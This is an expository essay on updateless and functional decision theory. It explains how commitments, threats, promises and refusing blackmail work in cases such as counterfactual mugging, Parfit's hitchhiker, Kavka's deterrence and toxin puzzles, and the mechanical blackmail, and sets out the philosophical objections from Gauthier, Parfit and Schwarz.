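# Commitments and threats in updateless decision theory

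## Commitments, threats and updateless choice: the basic ideas

In updateless decision theory (UDT), a rational agent should follow the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, whatever it has since observed. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and the prior is the set of probabilities the agent held before making any of those observations. In most other theories of choice, the agent is "updateful", meaning that it revises its probabilities after observing its situation and then takes the action that looks best under the revised probabilities.

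Updateful and updateless agents differ on acts that leave the agent worse off now and whose only benefit comes from someone having expected them. Examples are keeping a promise after the other side has already delivered and carrying out a threat that has failed to deter anyone. An updateful agent sees only a loss in these acts and tends to back out, while an updateless agent may go through with them. Other people can foresee what each agent will do. This difference accounts for most of what makes UDT attractive in bargaining and most of what makes it worrying.

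### Schelling on commitments, threats and promises

The vocabulary goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) dealt with bargaining between parties whose interests partly conflict and partly align. A commitment is a restriction on one's own later choices that others can know about and react to. Schelling argued that losing options can make a bargainer stronger. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who knows this has to plan for a fight to the finish. If the enemy doesn't know the bridge is gone, the army has given up its retreat for no benefit.

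A threat is a commitment to harm someone, at a cost to oneself, unless they comply. A promise is a commitment to benefit someone, at a cost to oneself, if they comply. Both definitions include a cost because someone who would want to do the thing anyway needs no commitment to do it. A threat or promise is credible when the other side has reason to expect the speaker to carry it out.

A game with two moves shows why it is hard to make a threat credible. Ann demands 10 from Ben, who moves first and either pays or refuses. If he refuses, Ann can punish him, in which case he loses 50 and she loses 5, or she can do nothing, in which case neither loses anything. Game theorists solve such a game by reasoning backward from the last move. Once Ben has refused, Ann does better by not punishing him. Ben can work this out in advance, so he refuses. Making the punishment ten times worse for Ben would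 not help Ann, because she would still lose 5 by carrying it out.

Now suppose Ann deposits 20 with a third party, who keeps the money if she lets a refusal pass, and Ben sees her do it. If Ben refused, Ann would lose 5 by punishing him and 20 by letting it pass, so she would punish him. Ben would rather lose 10 than 50, so he pays. Ann collects 10 and gets her deposit back, so she has gained by making one of her own options worse.

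Promises fail in the same way as threats. Suppose Ann can do Ben a favour worth 50 to him at a cost of 5 to her, and Ben promises her 10 afterwards. Once she has done the favour, he would rather keep the 10. Ann foresees this and doesn't do the favour, though both would have gained from the exchange. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper who has lost his nerve would release his victim if the victim could bind himself to keep quiet. Both sides lose a deal when a promise isn't credible, whereas the target of a threat is safe when the threat isn't credible. A general improvement in people's ability to commit can therefore do harm as well as good, even leaving aside what happens when two committed parties meet.

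### Chicken and the Ultimatum game

In the game of Chicken, each player wants to stand firm while the other yields, and both standing firm is worst for both. The traditional picture has two drivers heading straight at each other. With the following payoffs, the row player's first, a crash is very bad and yielding is only slightly annoying:

| | Other yields | Other stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
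| **Stand firm** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

If the players could agree to let a fair coin decide who yields, each would have an expected payoff of 2, the average of 5 and −1. That beats the 0 they get when both yield. Without such an agreement, each has to guess what the other will do. Standing firm has the higher expected payoff only if the other yields with probability above 99/104, or about 95 per cent, so a player who is only fairly confident that the other will yield should still yield. But if one player visibly commits to standing firm, the other no longer has to guess and will yield, because yielding gives −1 and standing firm gives −100. Both players can make this commitment, so each has a reason to do so before the other does, and if both succeed they crash.

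In the Ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder some part of 10 dollars. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money prefers 1 dollar to nothing, so a proposer who reasons backward offers 1 and keeps 9. But if the proposer knows the responder will reject anything below 5, he offers 5. By the same argument, a responder known to reject anything below 9 gets 9, unless the proposer has already made a commitment of his own.

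### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers have long argued over two updateful theories. In evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent rates an act by how good an outcome it would expect on learning that it had taken that act. In causal decision theory (CDT), an agent counts only what the act causes. The two theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has put 1,000,000 dollars in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. A second box, in plain view, holds 1,000 dollars. Under EDT the agent takes only the closed box, since people who do so can expect 990,000 dollars and people who take both can expect 11,000. Under CDT the agent takes both, because its choice can't change what is in the closed box and taking the second box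 adds 1,000 dollars. EDT gives an awkward result in a case where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent gives up smoking to avoid evidence that it has the lesion, even though giving up doesn't affect whether it has it.

CDT and EDT share a defect that matters more for commitments, which is dynamic inconsistency. An agent is dynamically inconsistent when the plan it would choose today for some later moment differs from what it will choose when that moment arrives. Impatience is a familiar cause. For example, someone prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but takes the 100 dollars when day 30 arrives. The LessWrong reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that discounting the future exponentially rather than hyperbolically removes this kind of inconsistency but not others.

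*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example that doesn't involve impatience. A CDT agent is about to be copied, and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Before the copying, the agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the change and the agent's payoff would rise from 1 to 2. After the copying, it sees no reason to make the same change, because changing itself no longer affects the copy. Its preferences are the same, but it now considers the causal effects of its actions from a later point in time. A CDT agent that foresees this will give up some payoff to commit itself before the copying.

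### Counterfactual mugging

Updateful reasoning does worst in a thought experiment from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), a post on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this theory developed. In a version with slightly different stakes, a perfectly honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for 100 dollars and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, she pays the agent 1,000 dollars, provided she predicts that the agent would have handed over the 100 dollars on heads. The agent learns of this arrangement only after the coin has landed heads, when the predictor asks for the money.

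| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −100 | +1,000 | ½ × (−100) + ½ × 1,000 = 450 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, anyone would choose the paying policy. After heads, an agent that updates gives the tails world a probability of zero, so it ignores the 1,000 dollars and compares losing 100 dollars with losing nothing. CDT and EDT agents therefore both refuse. An updateless agent also knows that the coin landed heads, but it pays because it still weights the two outcomes by their probabilities before the toss.

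Someone who knew of the game in advance could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit a large sum for refusing. Nesov deliberately ruled this out by having the agent learn of the game too late to sign anything, so the agent can earn the money only through its way of reasoning.

The predictor does not have to be infallible. If she is right with probability *p*, the paying policy is worth 500*p* − 50 and the refusing policy is worth 500(1 − *p*), so paying is the better policy whenever she is right more than 55 per cent of the time.

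Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but there is disagreement about whether it is rational to pay. It turns on whether a good policy makes for a good act once the agent knows which branch it is on. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks it need not. He grants that in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars. He still calls them irrational, because each of them could see an extra 1,000 dollars and didn't take it.

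Defenders of paying can answer with a symmetrical mugging. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for 100 dollars, and it pays 1,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays is certain to gain 900 dollars. An agent that reasons only about the outcome it sees, and treats the prediction about the other outcome as settled, refuses and is certain to gain nothing. This example removes the suspicion that paying is just a gamble that happened to go wrong. It does not quite refute Schwarz, who can repeat that the game rewards irrational people.

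Another objection, from the comments under Nesov's post, concerns the prior. The agent might instead have met a second being, equally honest, who pays 1,000 dollars only to agents that would have refused the mugger. One commenter supposed that the agent meets this being with probability *p* and the original mugger otherwise, and calculated that a policy of paying has the higher expected value only if *p* is below 9/29, about 31 per cent. So whether an updateless agent pays depends on how likely it thought each being was before it met one, even when the mugger is in front of it. How reasonable that seems depends on how far one trusts the prior.

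### UDT as a formula

The rule behind these verdicts fits on one line:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{w} P(w)\, U(w, \pi)$$

Here *w* ranges over the possible worlds, *P(w)* is the prior probability of a world, and *U(w, π)* is the utility of the outcome in that world if the agent follows policy *π*, including wherever somebody simulates or predicts the agent. The agent finds the best policy, then takes the action that policy assigns to the actual observation. An updateful agent would replace *P(w)* with *P(w | o)*, the probability of the world given observation *o*, and choose a single act.

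An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, because a policy may assign different acts to different observations, and good policies usually do. Suppose that what the agent does after observing *o* makes no difference in any world where it does not observe *o*. Those worlds then add the same amount to the policy's expected utility whatever the agent does after *o*, so the best response to *o* is the one that maximises utility across the worlds that contain *o*, weighted by their priors. Ordinary updating gives the same answer, because it only rescales those weights. Updateless and updateful agents disagree only when an act in one world affects another, usually because somebody predicts the act.

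Wei Dai set out the idea in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI that can read its own source code *S*, receives an input *X* containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output *Y*. The possible worlds are programs, some of which call *S* as a subroutine. Choosing *Y* determines what all those calls return, as well as what any logically equivalent subroutine returns. As a check, Dai has the AI predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls, with a logarithmic score for accuracy. The best output at each draw is the proportion of red among the remaining balls. Bayesian updating gives the same answer, though the AI's algorithm has no updating step.

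Dai's first version had a bug. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states it like this: on receiving *X*, the algorithm returns the output *Y* that maximises

$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_{E} M(X, Y, E)\, U(E)$$

where *E* is a possible history of how all the programs run and *M* is the probability of that history if the algorithm answers *X* with *Y*. Dai called *M* a "mathematical intuition" and left its workings open. The formula optimises the answer to one input at a time, and Dai had assumed that the best overall strategy would somehow fall out of this. In February 2010 he posted a counter-example. Two copies of an agent receive the numbers 1 and 2, and each picks A or B without talking to the other. They win 10 dollars each if their picks differ. Copy 1 has no reason to favour A over B, copy 2 is in the same position, and both may well settle on A.

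The repaired version, UDT 1.1, ranks whole mappings *f* from inputs to outputs:

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f, E)\, U(E)$$

Two of the four mappings in the copying game win, including "A if numbered 1, B if numbered 2". Both copies run the same search and break the tie in the same way, so they choose the same mapping, and each takes the action it assigns to its number. Since this calculation doesn't use the actual input, the agent can do it once and look up the answers afterwards. Choosing whole policies is essential for threats, because a threat is a plan for what to do if the other side refuses, and it is valuable mostly in the cases where the other side complies.

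### Logical correlation and functional decision theory

All of this relies on a link between an agent's choice and events the choice does not cause. Two agents' choices are logically correlated when they depend on each other through similar reasoning, even without a causal link. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other almost certainly will too, though neither has sent the other a signal. If both calculators are pink, that match is only a coincidence, because the second would still be pink if the first were green.

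An agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against its own copy is in the calculators' position. The copy reaches the same conclusion as the agent, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each or 1 each, and the agent cooperates out of self-interest. Cooperating can still be better when the match is imperfect. If the opponent makes the same choice 90 per cent of the time, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2. The advantage disappears when the match rate falls to 75 per cent, so a loose similarity between two reasoners is not enough.

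Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced in that paper, is built around this link. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. It considers everything that would change if that output were different, including predictions, whereas a CDT agent considers only what its physical act would cause. The FDT agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In the lesion case it smokes, because the lesion does not compute or predict anything about the agent.

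FDT and UDT are closely related, and much of the literature treats them as nearly interchangeable. In Yudkowsky and Soares's equation for FDT, an observation changes which output the agent is choosing but not the probabilities, so an agent that follows the equation pays in the counterfactual mugging. The equation picks one act for one observation, as Dai's first version of UDT did. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a formulation that ranks policies, which matters in some dilemmas with several agents. The main remaining difference is how the theories describe the world. Dai used programs and an unspecified intuition about them, while FDT needs a graph of what depends on what.

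Neither theory includes a way to obtain that information, which is a serious gap. A deterministic program has only one possible output for a given input, so asking what would have followed from a different output means reasoning from a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein examine a version of UDT that searches for proofs of the form "if the agent adopts this policy, this outcome follows", starting from the best outcome. Applied to a trivial program that always answers "Low", the search can find a valid proof that "Medium" would have led to the best outcome, because it is provable in arithmetic that the program never answers "Medium", and anything follows from a false assumption. In 2015 they knew of no satisfactory formalisation, and two years later Yudkowsky and Soares still called discovering what depends on a program's output perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Thought experiments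 avoid the difficulty by stipulating how good the predictor is. Two real bargainers have to estimate how closely their choices are linked, with little help from the theory.

### Why an updateless agent need not bind itself

Ann needed a deposit because, at the last move, she would have preferred not to punish Ben's refusal. If Ann is updateless, she ranks her policies before the game starts. Suppose Ben can predict her reliably and responds to what he predicts. The policy of punishing refusals gets her 10, and the policy of not punishing them gets her nothing. She adopts the punishing policy, and if Ben refuses after all, she carries it out and loses 5, because she still chooses by her prior, under which that policy was best. The deposit would add nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that binding oneself takes foresight and often money, and that an agent that predictably acts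 as it would have bound itself to act doesn't need to do so. Such an agent also gets the benefits of commitment in situations it never foresaw, such as the mugging, where no contract was on offer.

People who find this absurd may prefer the interpretation in *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, where the agent cooperates with its past self, much as a person keeps a promise to someone else. This interpretation leads to the same recommendations.

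An updateless agent can commit without a deposit, but that doesn't make its commitment credible. Ann's deposit changed what she would do and let Ben see the change. Being updateless has only the first effect, so an updateless agent whose mind others can't read behaves much like any other agent. If Ben can't tell what kind of agent Ann is, her policy doesn't influence his choice. Punishing him would then hurt her and gain her nothing, so under the formula her best policy is not to punish him.

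Whether Ann should threaten Ben also depends on her prior. Suppose she assigns probability *r* to Ben refusing no matter what he predicts about her. The punishing policy is then worth 10(1 − *r*) − 5*r*, which is positive only when *r* is below two thirds. Above that, she makes no threats. Ben can also reason about policies, and if Ann is the one predicting, a policy of never paying lets him keep his 10. This is roughly why Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents resist extortion. Ann and Ben each do well if the other is the one who adapts, but the formula does not determine which of them will.

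## Is it rational to carry out a promise or threat that no longer pays?

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a traveller whose car breaks down in the desert at night. He has no money on him, so he promises the only other driver on the road a reward once they reach his home. Nothing could force him to pay then, but the driver is a good judge of people and gives him a lift only if she predicts that he will pay. Decision theorists call this case Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose staying in the desert would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000, the reward is $1,000, and the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time.

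Once home, a CDT agent keeps the money, because paying would cost it 1,000 dollars and could not cause a rescue that has already happened. An EDT agent also keeps the money, even though it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In that problem the agent hasn't seen inside the closed box, so taking only that box is evidence that it is full. The hitchhiker is already home and knows that the driver stopped, so paying would give him no new evidence about it. The driver will usually foresee that either agent would keep the money, and so will drive on.

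An updateless agent compares the two policies as they looked before the driver decided. The expected loss from paying is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 dollars. The expected loss from not paying is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars, so the agent pays. With stakes this unequal, paying is the better policy even if the driver is right only slightly more than half the time.

This verdict is easier to accept than paying in the counterfactual mugging, because the hitchhiker has already received what he is paying for. But Parfit did not conclude that paying is rational. He was examining the Self-interest Theory, on which a rational person does whatever will be best for himself. As Adams reports in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989), Parfit held that people are often worse off if they are "never self-denying", or disposed never to do anything they believe will be worse for themselves.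 He thought the theory could still be true despite this drawback.

### Kavka's two puzzles

An agent gains nothing by carrying out a threat that has already failed. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) considers a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. A bluff would probably fail, because the enemy has spies. If the enemy attacks anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

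Kavka argued that the nation is right to form the intention to retaliate, since the intention will very likely prevent a catastrophe and carries only a small risk of the nation having to act on it. He thought it would still be wrong to retaliate. He also argued that a rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention. Vowing to retaliate isn't enough, because a rational person's intentions depend on what he sees reason to do. Such a person would have to corrupt himself first, for example through a re-education programme that made him care more about revenge than about innocent lives.

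Kavka's paradox is about morality, but a similar one arises from self-interest alone. Suppose an attack would reduce the defender's utility by 100, and retaliating would reduce it by a further 20. If the defender threatens to retaliate and the enemy believes the threat, the chance of attack falls from 30 to 10 per cent.

| Policy | Chance of attack | Loss if attacked | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
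| Make no threat | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| Threaten and retaliate | 10% | 120 | 12 |
| Bluff, and the enemy believes it | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Bluff, and the enemy sees through it | 30% | 100 | 30 |

The sincere threat cuts the expected loss from 30 to 12, because it saves 20 in expected damage from attacks and adds 2 in expected retaliation costs. After an attack, however, the defender has already lost 100, and retaliating would raise the loss to 120. CDT and EDT agents therefore don't retaliate, and an enemy who knows this ignores their threats. An updateless agent retaliates if the sincere threat was its best policy.

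An updateless agent would rather bluff than make a sincere threat, provided that bluffing kept the chance of attack below 12 per cent. If a sincere threat leaves a 10 per cent chance of attack, it beats making no threat only if retaliating would lower the agent's utility by less than 200. The loss might be well above that for an agent whose utility function includes the lives of the enemy's civilians, and under UDT such an agent would not make the threat.

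Kavka's later paper, *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), gives a version with no enemy and no moral stakes. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks her intention, and if she has it, the money is in her account by ten in the morning, hours before she is due to drink. She is free to change her mind after that. The contract forbids hypnosis and any arrangement that would give her a new reason to drink, such as hiring someone to kill her if she doesn't.

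She would happily accept a day's illness for a million dollars, but the money is for intending to drink the toxin, whether or not she drinks it. At midnight she can see that she will have no reason to drink it tomorrow, and if she is planning to change her mind, she doesn't intend to drink it. Kavka concluded that people can't intend whatever they want to, just as they can't believe whatever they want to.

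An updateless agent drinks the toxin if the scanner's reading depends on whether the agent will drink it that afternoon. If the scanner only detected a state of mind at midnight that the agent could have without drinking later, the best policy would be to have that state of mind, collect the money and pour the toxin away.

### When the plan has failed

An agent keeps a promise in the history where its plan worked, but carries out a threat in the history where its plan failed. The hitchhiker who hands over 1,000 dollars is safely home and better off than if he had been unable to make a believable promise. The defender who retaliates is worse off than if it had never made the threat.

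The UDT formula ignores this difference because it doesn't require a policy's benefits to occur in the same history as its losses.

Promises can also go wrong. In an example from Gauthier (1994), *Assure and Threaten*, a farmer wants his neighbour's help with the harvest and offers to help her in return. Without her help, he gets 5. If they help each other, he gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, which averages 6.4, so the promise is worth making. Suppose the neighbour helps and the farmer is then unlucky. Keeping his promise would leave him with 0, which is worse than the 5 he would have had if he had made no promise. The neighbour would turn him down if he promised to help only if he is lucky. She gets 10 if he returns her help and 0 if he doesn't, so she would expect only 8 from helping him, and she can get 9 by harvesting alone.

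### Where the philosophers disagree

The deterrence and toxin cases set three plausible claims against each other:

- It is rational to form the intention, because forming it has the best expected result.
- If it is rational to form an intention and nothing unforeseen happens, it is rational to act on it.
- It is irrational to act on this intention, because acting on it costs something and gains nothing.

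Kavka gives up the link between forming an intention and acting on it, and David Lewis sided with him in *Devil's Bargains*. *Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin 1985) describes both as holding that whether one may threaten and whether one may carry out the threat are logically independent questions. Under UDT, as in Kavka's view, retaliating gains nothing once the attack has happened, but this does not make retaliating irrational. An updateless agent therefore has no trouble forming the intention. It expects to retaliate because its decision rule requires it, and it needs no desire for revenge.

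In 1984, David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to make a threat, it is also rational to carry it out, even after it has failed. As he later described this view, an agent whose threat has failed looks back at her reasons for making it, and carries it out if it was rational given what she knew then. This is very close to updateless decision theory. The main difference is that Gauthier's agent must actually have made a threat or a promise, whereas an updateless agent follows the best policy even if it never thought about the situation beforehand.

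By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind about threats, though he still thought it rational to keep most promises and to drink the toxin. His new test was whether honouring a commitment leaves the agent better off than if she had never made it. The hitchhiker passes this test. So does a buyer who offers 100 dollars for an object worth 100 to her, even if she should have known the owner would sell it for 50, because she is no worse off than with no deal. The defender who retaliates fails the test. An enemy that attacked despite the threat would presumably have attacked without it, so the defender would have lost 100 if she had made no threat, and she loses 120 by retaliating. Since a rational agent can foresee this, she can't sincerely make the threat.

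Gauthier's reason for the change is that an agent whose threat fails learns that making it was a mistake, however sensible it looked beforehand. If she carries it out anyway, she is acting "in direct disregard of this new knowledge". This point is central to the dispute about updating, because an updateless agent deliberately acts this way.

Gauthier argued that carrying out a threat can be rational if the agent judges its whole policy of threatening. Suppose a defender faces ten potential attackers, each like the one in the table. Without threats, it expects three attacks and a loss of 300. If it threatens all ten and one attacks, retaliating brings its total loss to 120. This is still less than the loss it expected without the policy, so on Gauthier's view it is rational to retaliate.

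Now suppose that the defender loses 1,000 by retaliating and that the threat lowers the chance of each attack to 1 per cent. The expected loss per attacker is 11, compared with 30 without the threat, so an updateless agent makes the threat. But if it failed once, the defender would lose 1,100, far more than the 300 it expected to lose without threats. Gauthier calls such a threat "apocalyptic" and holds that a rational agent can't sincerely make it, which plainly conflicts with UDT. He admitted that this was a drawback of his view, because an apocalyptic threat might be the only thing that would save the agent. He thought some drawback of this kind was unavoidable, since no account of reasons lets an agent expect to do best as judged from every point in time.

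Edward McClennen reached a position like Gauthier's by considering how agents plan. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) he defended "resolute choice", in which an agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out even if it would choose differently when deciding afresh. A more cautious planner rules out plans it would later abandon, or pays for a device that forces it to follow through. The resolute agent avoids that expense. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) criticises both McClennen and Gauthier for answering Kavka by connecting the rationality of forming an intention with the rationality of acting on it. UDT and resolute choice recommend the same act whenever the agent has adopted the plan that was best under its prior. In the counterfactual mugging the agent had no chance to adopt a plan, but UDT still recommends paying.

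Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute, meaning willing to stick to a plan that conflicts with its present preferences. According to some of these arguments, it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. They don't describe an updateless agent very well, since it can reconsider as often as it likes and will get the same answer each time. According to others, which are closer to UDT, an agent should deliberate in the way that serves it best and then act on the result, even against its preferences at the time. Andreou points out that if resoluteness is rational, paying to remove or penalise one's other options may be needlessly roundabout. Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same point about FDT.

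### Does UDT confuse a good disposition with a good act?

Parfit (2001) rejected Gauthier's approach altogether, arguing in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition but irrational to act on it. In his example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who watches him take it, sees that threats are now pointless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Having the disposition is good for him, so Gauthier's theory seems to count the burning as rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

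An updateless agent can agree with Parfit here. The robber is responding to the drug and would leave whether or not the man burned anything, so the best policy is to take the drug and then do as little damage as possible. Under UDT, an act that comes from a useful disposition but harms the agent is rational only if the other side's behaviour depends on whether the agent would perform it. In the hitchhiker case, the driver is trying to predict whether the hitchhiker will pay, so a policy of keeping the money makes her more likely to leave him behind.

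Parfit could reply that only the hitchhiker's disposition matters to the driver, and that his later payment is an unwelcome side effect. Even someone strongly disposed to pay could still keep the money, in the sense of "could" that matters for judging what is rational. Defenders of UDT can grant that the hitchhiker could keep the money, but they say he shouldn't, because keeping it was the worse policy.

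That answer needs more support than the fact that agents who pay do better. Gauthier argued that people would be better off believing his theory, and Parfit replied that a belief can be useful without being true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that an act is rational only when the person doing it is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie, the belief would be useful but still false. The same reply works against some arguments for UDT. Soares and Fallenstein describe a CDT agent that would rewrite itself before being copied. Their example shows that a different decision procedure can be worth having, but not that the acts it recommends are rational.

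The charge of confusion is harder to sustain against UDT. Andreou suggests that acts and ways of deliberating seem to get conflicting verdicts only when people judge one as a whole and the other moment by moment. An agent using UDT avoids that mismatch because it judges both the policy and the act by the same prior. The disagreement is over whether an agent that has since learned more should still judge by that prior. Parfit asks about the defender whose threat has failed, "why should she remain faithful now?" Under UDT, the only answer is that retaliating was part of the best policy before she knew the threat would fail, which Parfit already knew when he asked.

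## Refusing blackmail as a policy

An updateless defender retaliates after an attack because threatening to retaliate was its best policy beforehand. The target of a threat can reason in the same way and refuse to pay a blackmailer, even after the demand has arrived and paying has become the cheaper option. The argument has four steps:

1. The blackmailer loses something if she makes a threat and the target refuses, so she threatens only those she expects to pay.
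2. She is good at predicting how a target would respond to a threat.
3. A target whose policy is to refuse will therefore receive few threats.
4. On average, a refuser loses less to those few threats than a payer loses in payments.

The first two steps are assumptions about the blackmailer, and the last depends on the numbers. Deciding what counts as a threat is a separate problem, but the cases below are clear.

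### The mechanical blackmailer

Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument with a case they call the Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target, and publishing it would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program to publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. Because publication would hurt her too, she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay, and she predicts perfectly.

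CDT and EDT agents pay, because once the program is running they can lose either 1,000 or 1,000,000 dollars. The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program. An FDT agent considers what would happen under each possible output of its decision procedure. If the output were "pay", the blackmailer would have predicted that and the agent would lose 1,000 dollars. If it were "refuse", she would have predicted that and never started the program. The FDT agent therefore refuses as a policy and never gets a letter. An updateless agent reaches the same answer by comparing policies. This is unsurprising, since *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory.

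The agent still refuses if the blackmailer makes occasional mistakes. Suppose she always recognises a payer but takes a refuser for a payer 0.09 per cent of the time. Refusing then costs 900 dollars on average and paying costs 1,000. The FDT agent refuses even with the letter in its hand, knowing that she has misjudged it. At an error rate of 0.11 per cent, refusing would cost 1,100 dollars on average, and the agent would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print this second figure as 0.011 per cent, evidently a slip, since the break-even rate is 0.1 per cent.)

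Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a way to extract money by letter without threatening anyone. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her 1,000,000 dollars. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for 1,000 dollars in just two cases: the house is clean and she will pay, or it is infested and she won't. An EDT agent pays, because once the letter has arrived, paying is proof that the house is clean. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

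### How good the blackmailer has to be

Now suppose that paying costs the target 2 and exposure costs it 10. The blackmailer judges payers and refusers equally well, with accuracy *a*, and threatens only when she predicts payment. A refuser gets a threat only if she misjudges it, so it expects to lose 10(1 − *a*). A payer gets a threat only if she judges it correctly, so it expects to lose 2*a*. Refusing is the better policy when

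$$10(1-a) < 2a, \quad \text{that is, when } a > \tfrac{5}{6}.$$

| Accuracy | Refuser's expected loss | Payer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.00 | 1.40 |
| 83.3% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 1.98 |

Some blackmailers may make threats regardless of what they predict, perhaps because they have committed to doing so. Let *r* be the chance that the target faces one of these blackmailers, and suppose that all the others predict perfectly. A refuser loses 10*r* on average, while a payer always receives a threat and loses 2, so refusing is better only if *r* is below 20 per cent. If the other blackmailers predict correctly only 90 per cent of the time, the limit falls to about 9 per cent.

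Both thresholds come from the same condition. Exposure is five times as bad as paying, so refusing is the better policy when a refuser is less than one fifth as likely as a payer to be threatened. A blackmailer's record of predicting who will pay can mislead a target about whether this condition holds. If 95 per cent of people pay and she threatens everyone, her guess that each target will pay is right 95 per cent of the time, but refusing does not make a threat less likely. The target needs to know how much a different policy would change her behaviour.

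### Schwarz: ruin for the sake of a dollar

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, discusses a similar case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy has found out. If she demands hush money and he exposes her instead of paying, the indiscretion and the blackmail both become public, which is worse for each of them than if he had paid. Schwarz agrees that Donald would be better off if Stormy knew he would expose her anyway, because she would then leave him alone, but he considers this simply a case where being irrational is an advantage.

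Schwarz then lowers the blackmailer's demand to a single payment of one dollar, when exposure would ruin the target. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, and the target will certainly never face a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse. Someone who refuses blackmail would probably never have received the demand, but he considers this irrelevant to a person who already has it: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

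An FDT agent would pay the dollar in most versions of this case. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only when the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer less than about once in a million times, and no human blackmailer is that accurate. This makes FDT look less reckless, but it doesn't answer Schwarz's objection, because he can stipulate any accuracy he likes.

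In the comments under his post, one reader objected that a perfect predictor would never blackmail a refuser, so the case contradicts itself. Schwarz replied that he had meant a fallible predictor. Another reader quoted a LessWrong reply suggesting that the person reading the letter may exist only hypothetically, in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real. That seems right for ordinary blackmailers, who can predict how someone will respond without creating anything that could wonder whether it exists. If the blackmailer ran a detailed simulation, the target couldn't be sure. Even a CDT agent that cared about its original would then have some reason to refuse, because refusing inside the simulation would cause the blackmailer to leave the original alone.

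Much of the remaining disagreement is about whose losses to count. Suppose there are 1,000 refusers and 1,000 payers, and a blackmailer who predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time whether someone will pay. Anyone who pays loses 2, and anyone who is exposed loses 10. She threatens about 10 of the refusers, who lose 100 between them, and about 990 of the payers, who lose 1,980. Refusers do far better as a group, but among people who receive a threat, each refuser loses 10 and each payer loses 2. Schwarz accepts both comparisons but thinks the second is closer to the right test of a decision theory, because it takes each decision problem as given, however the agent got into it. He admits he can't prove this, and he doesn't think his opponents can prove their verdict from neutral premises either.

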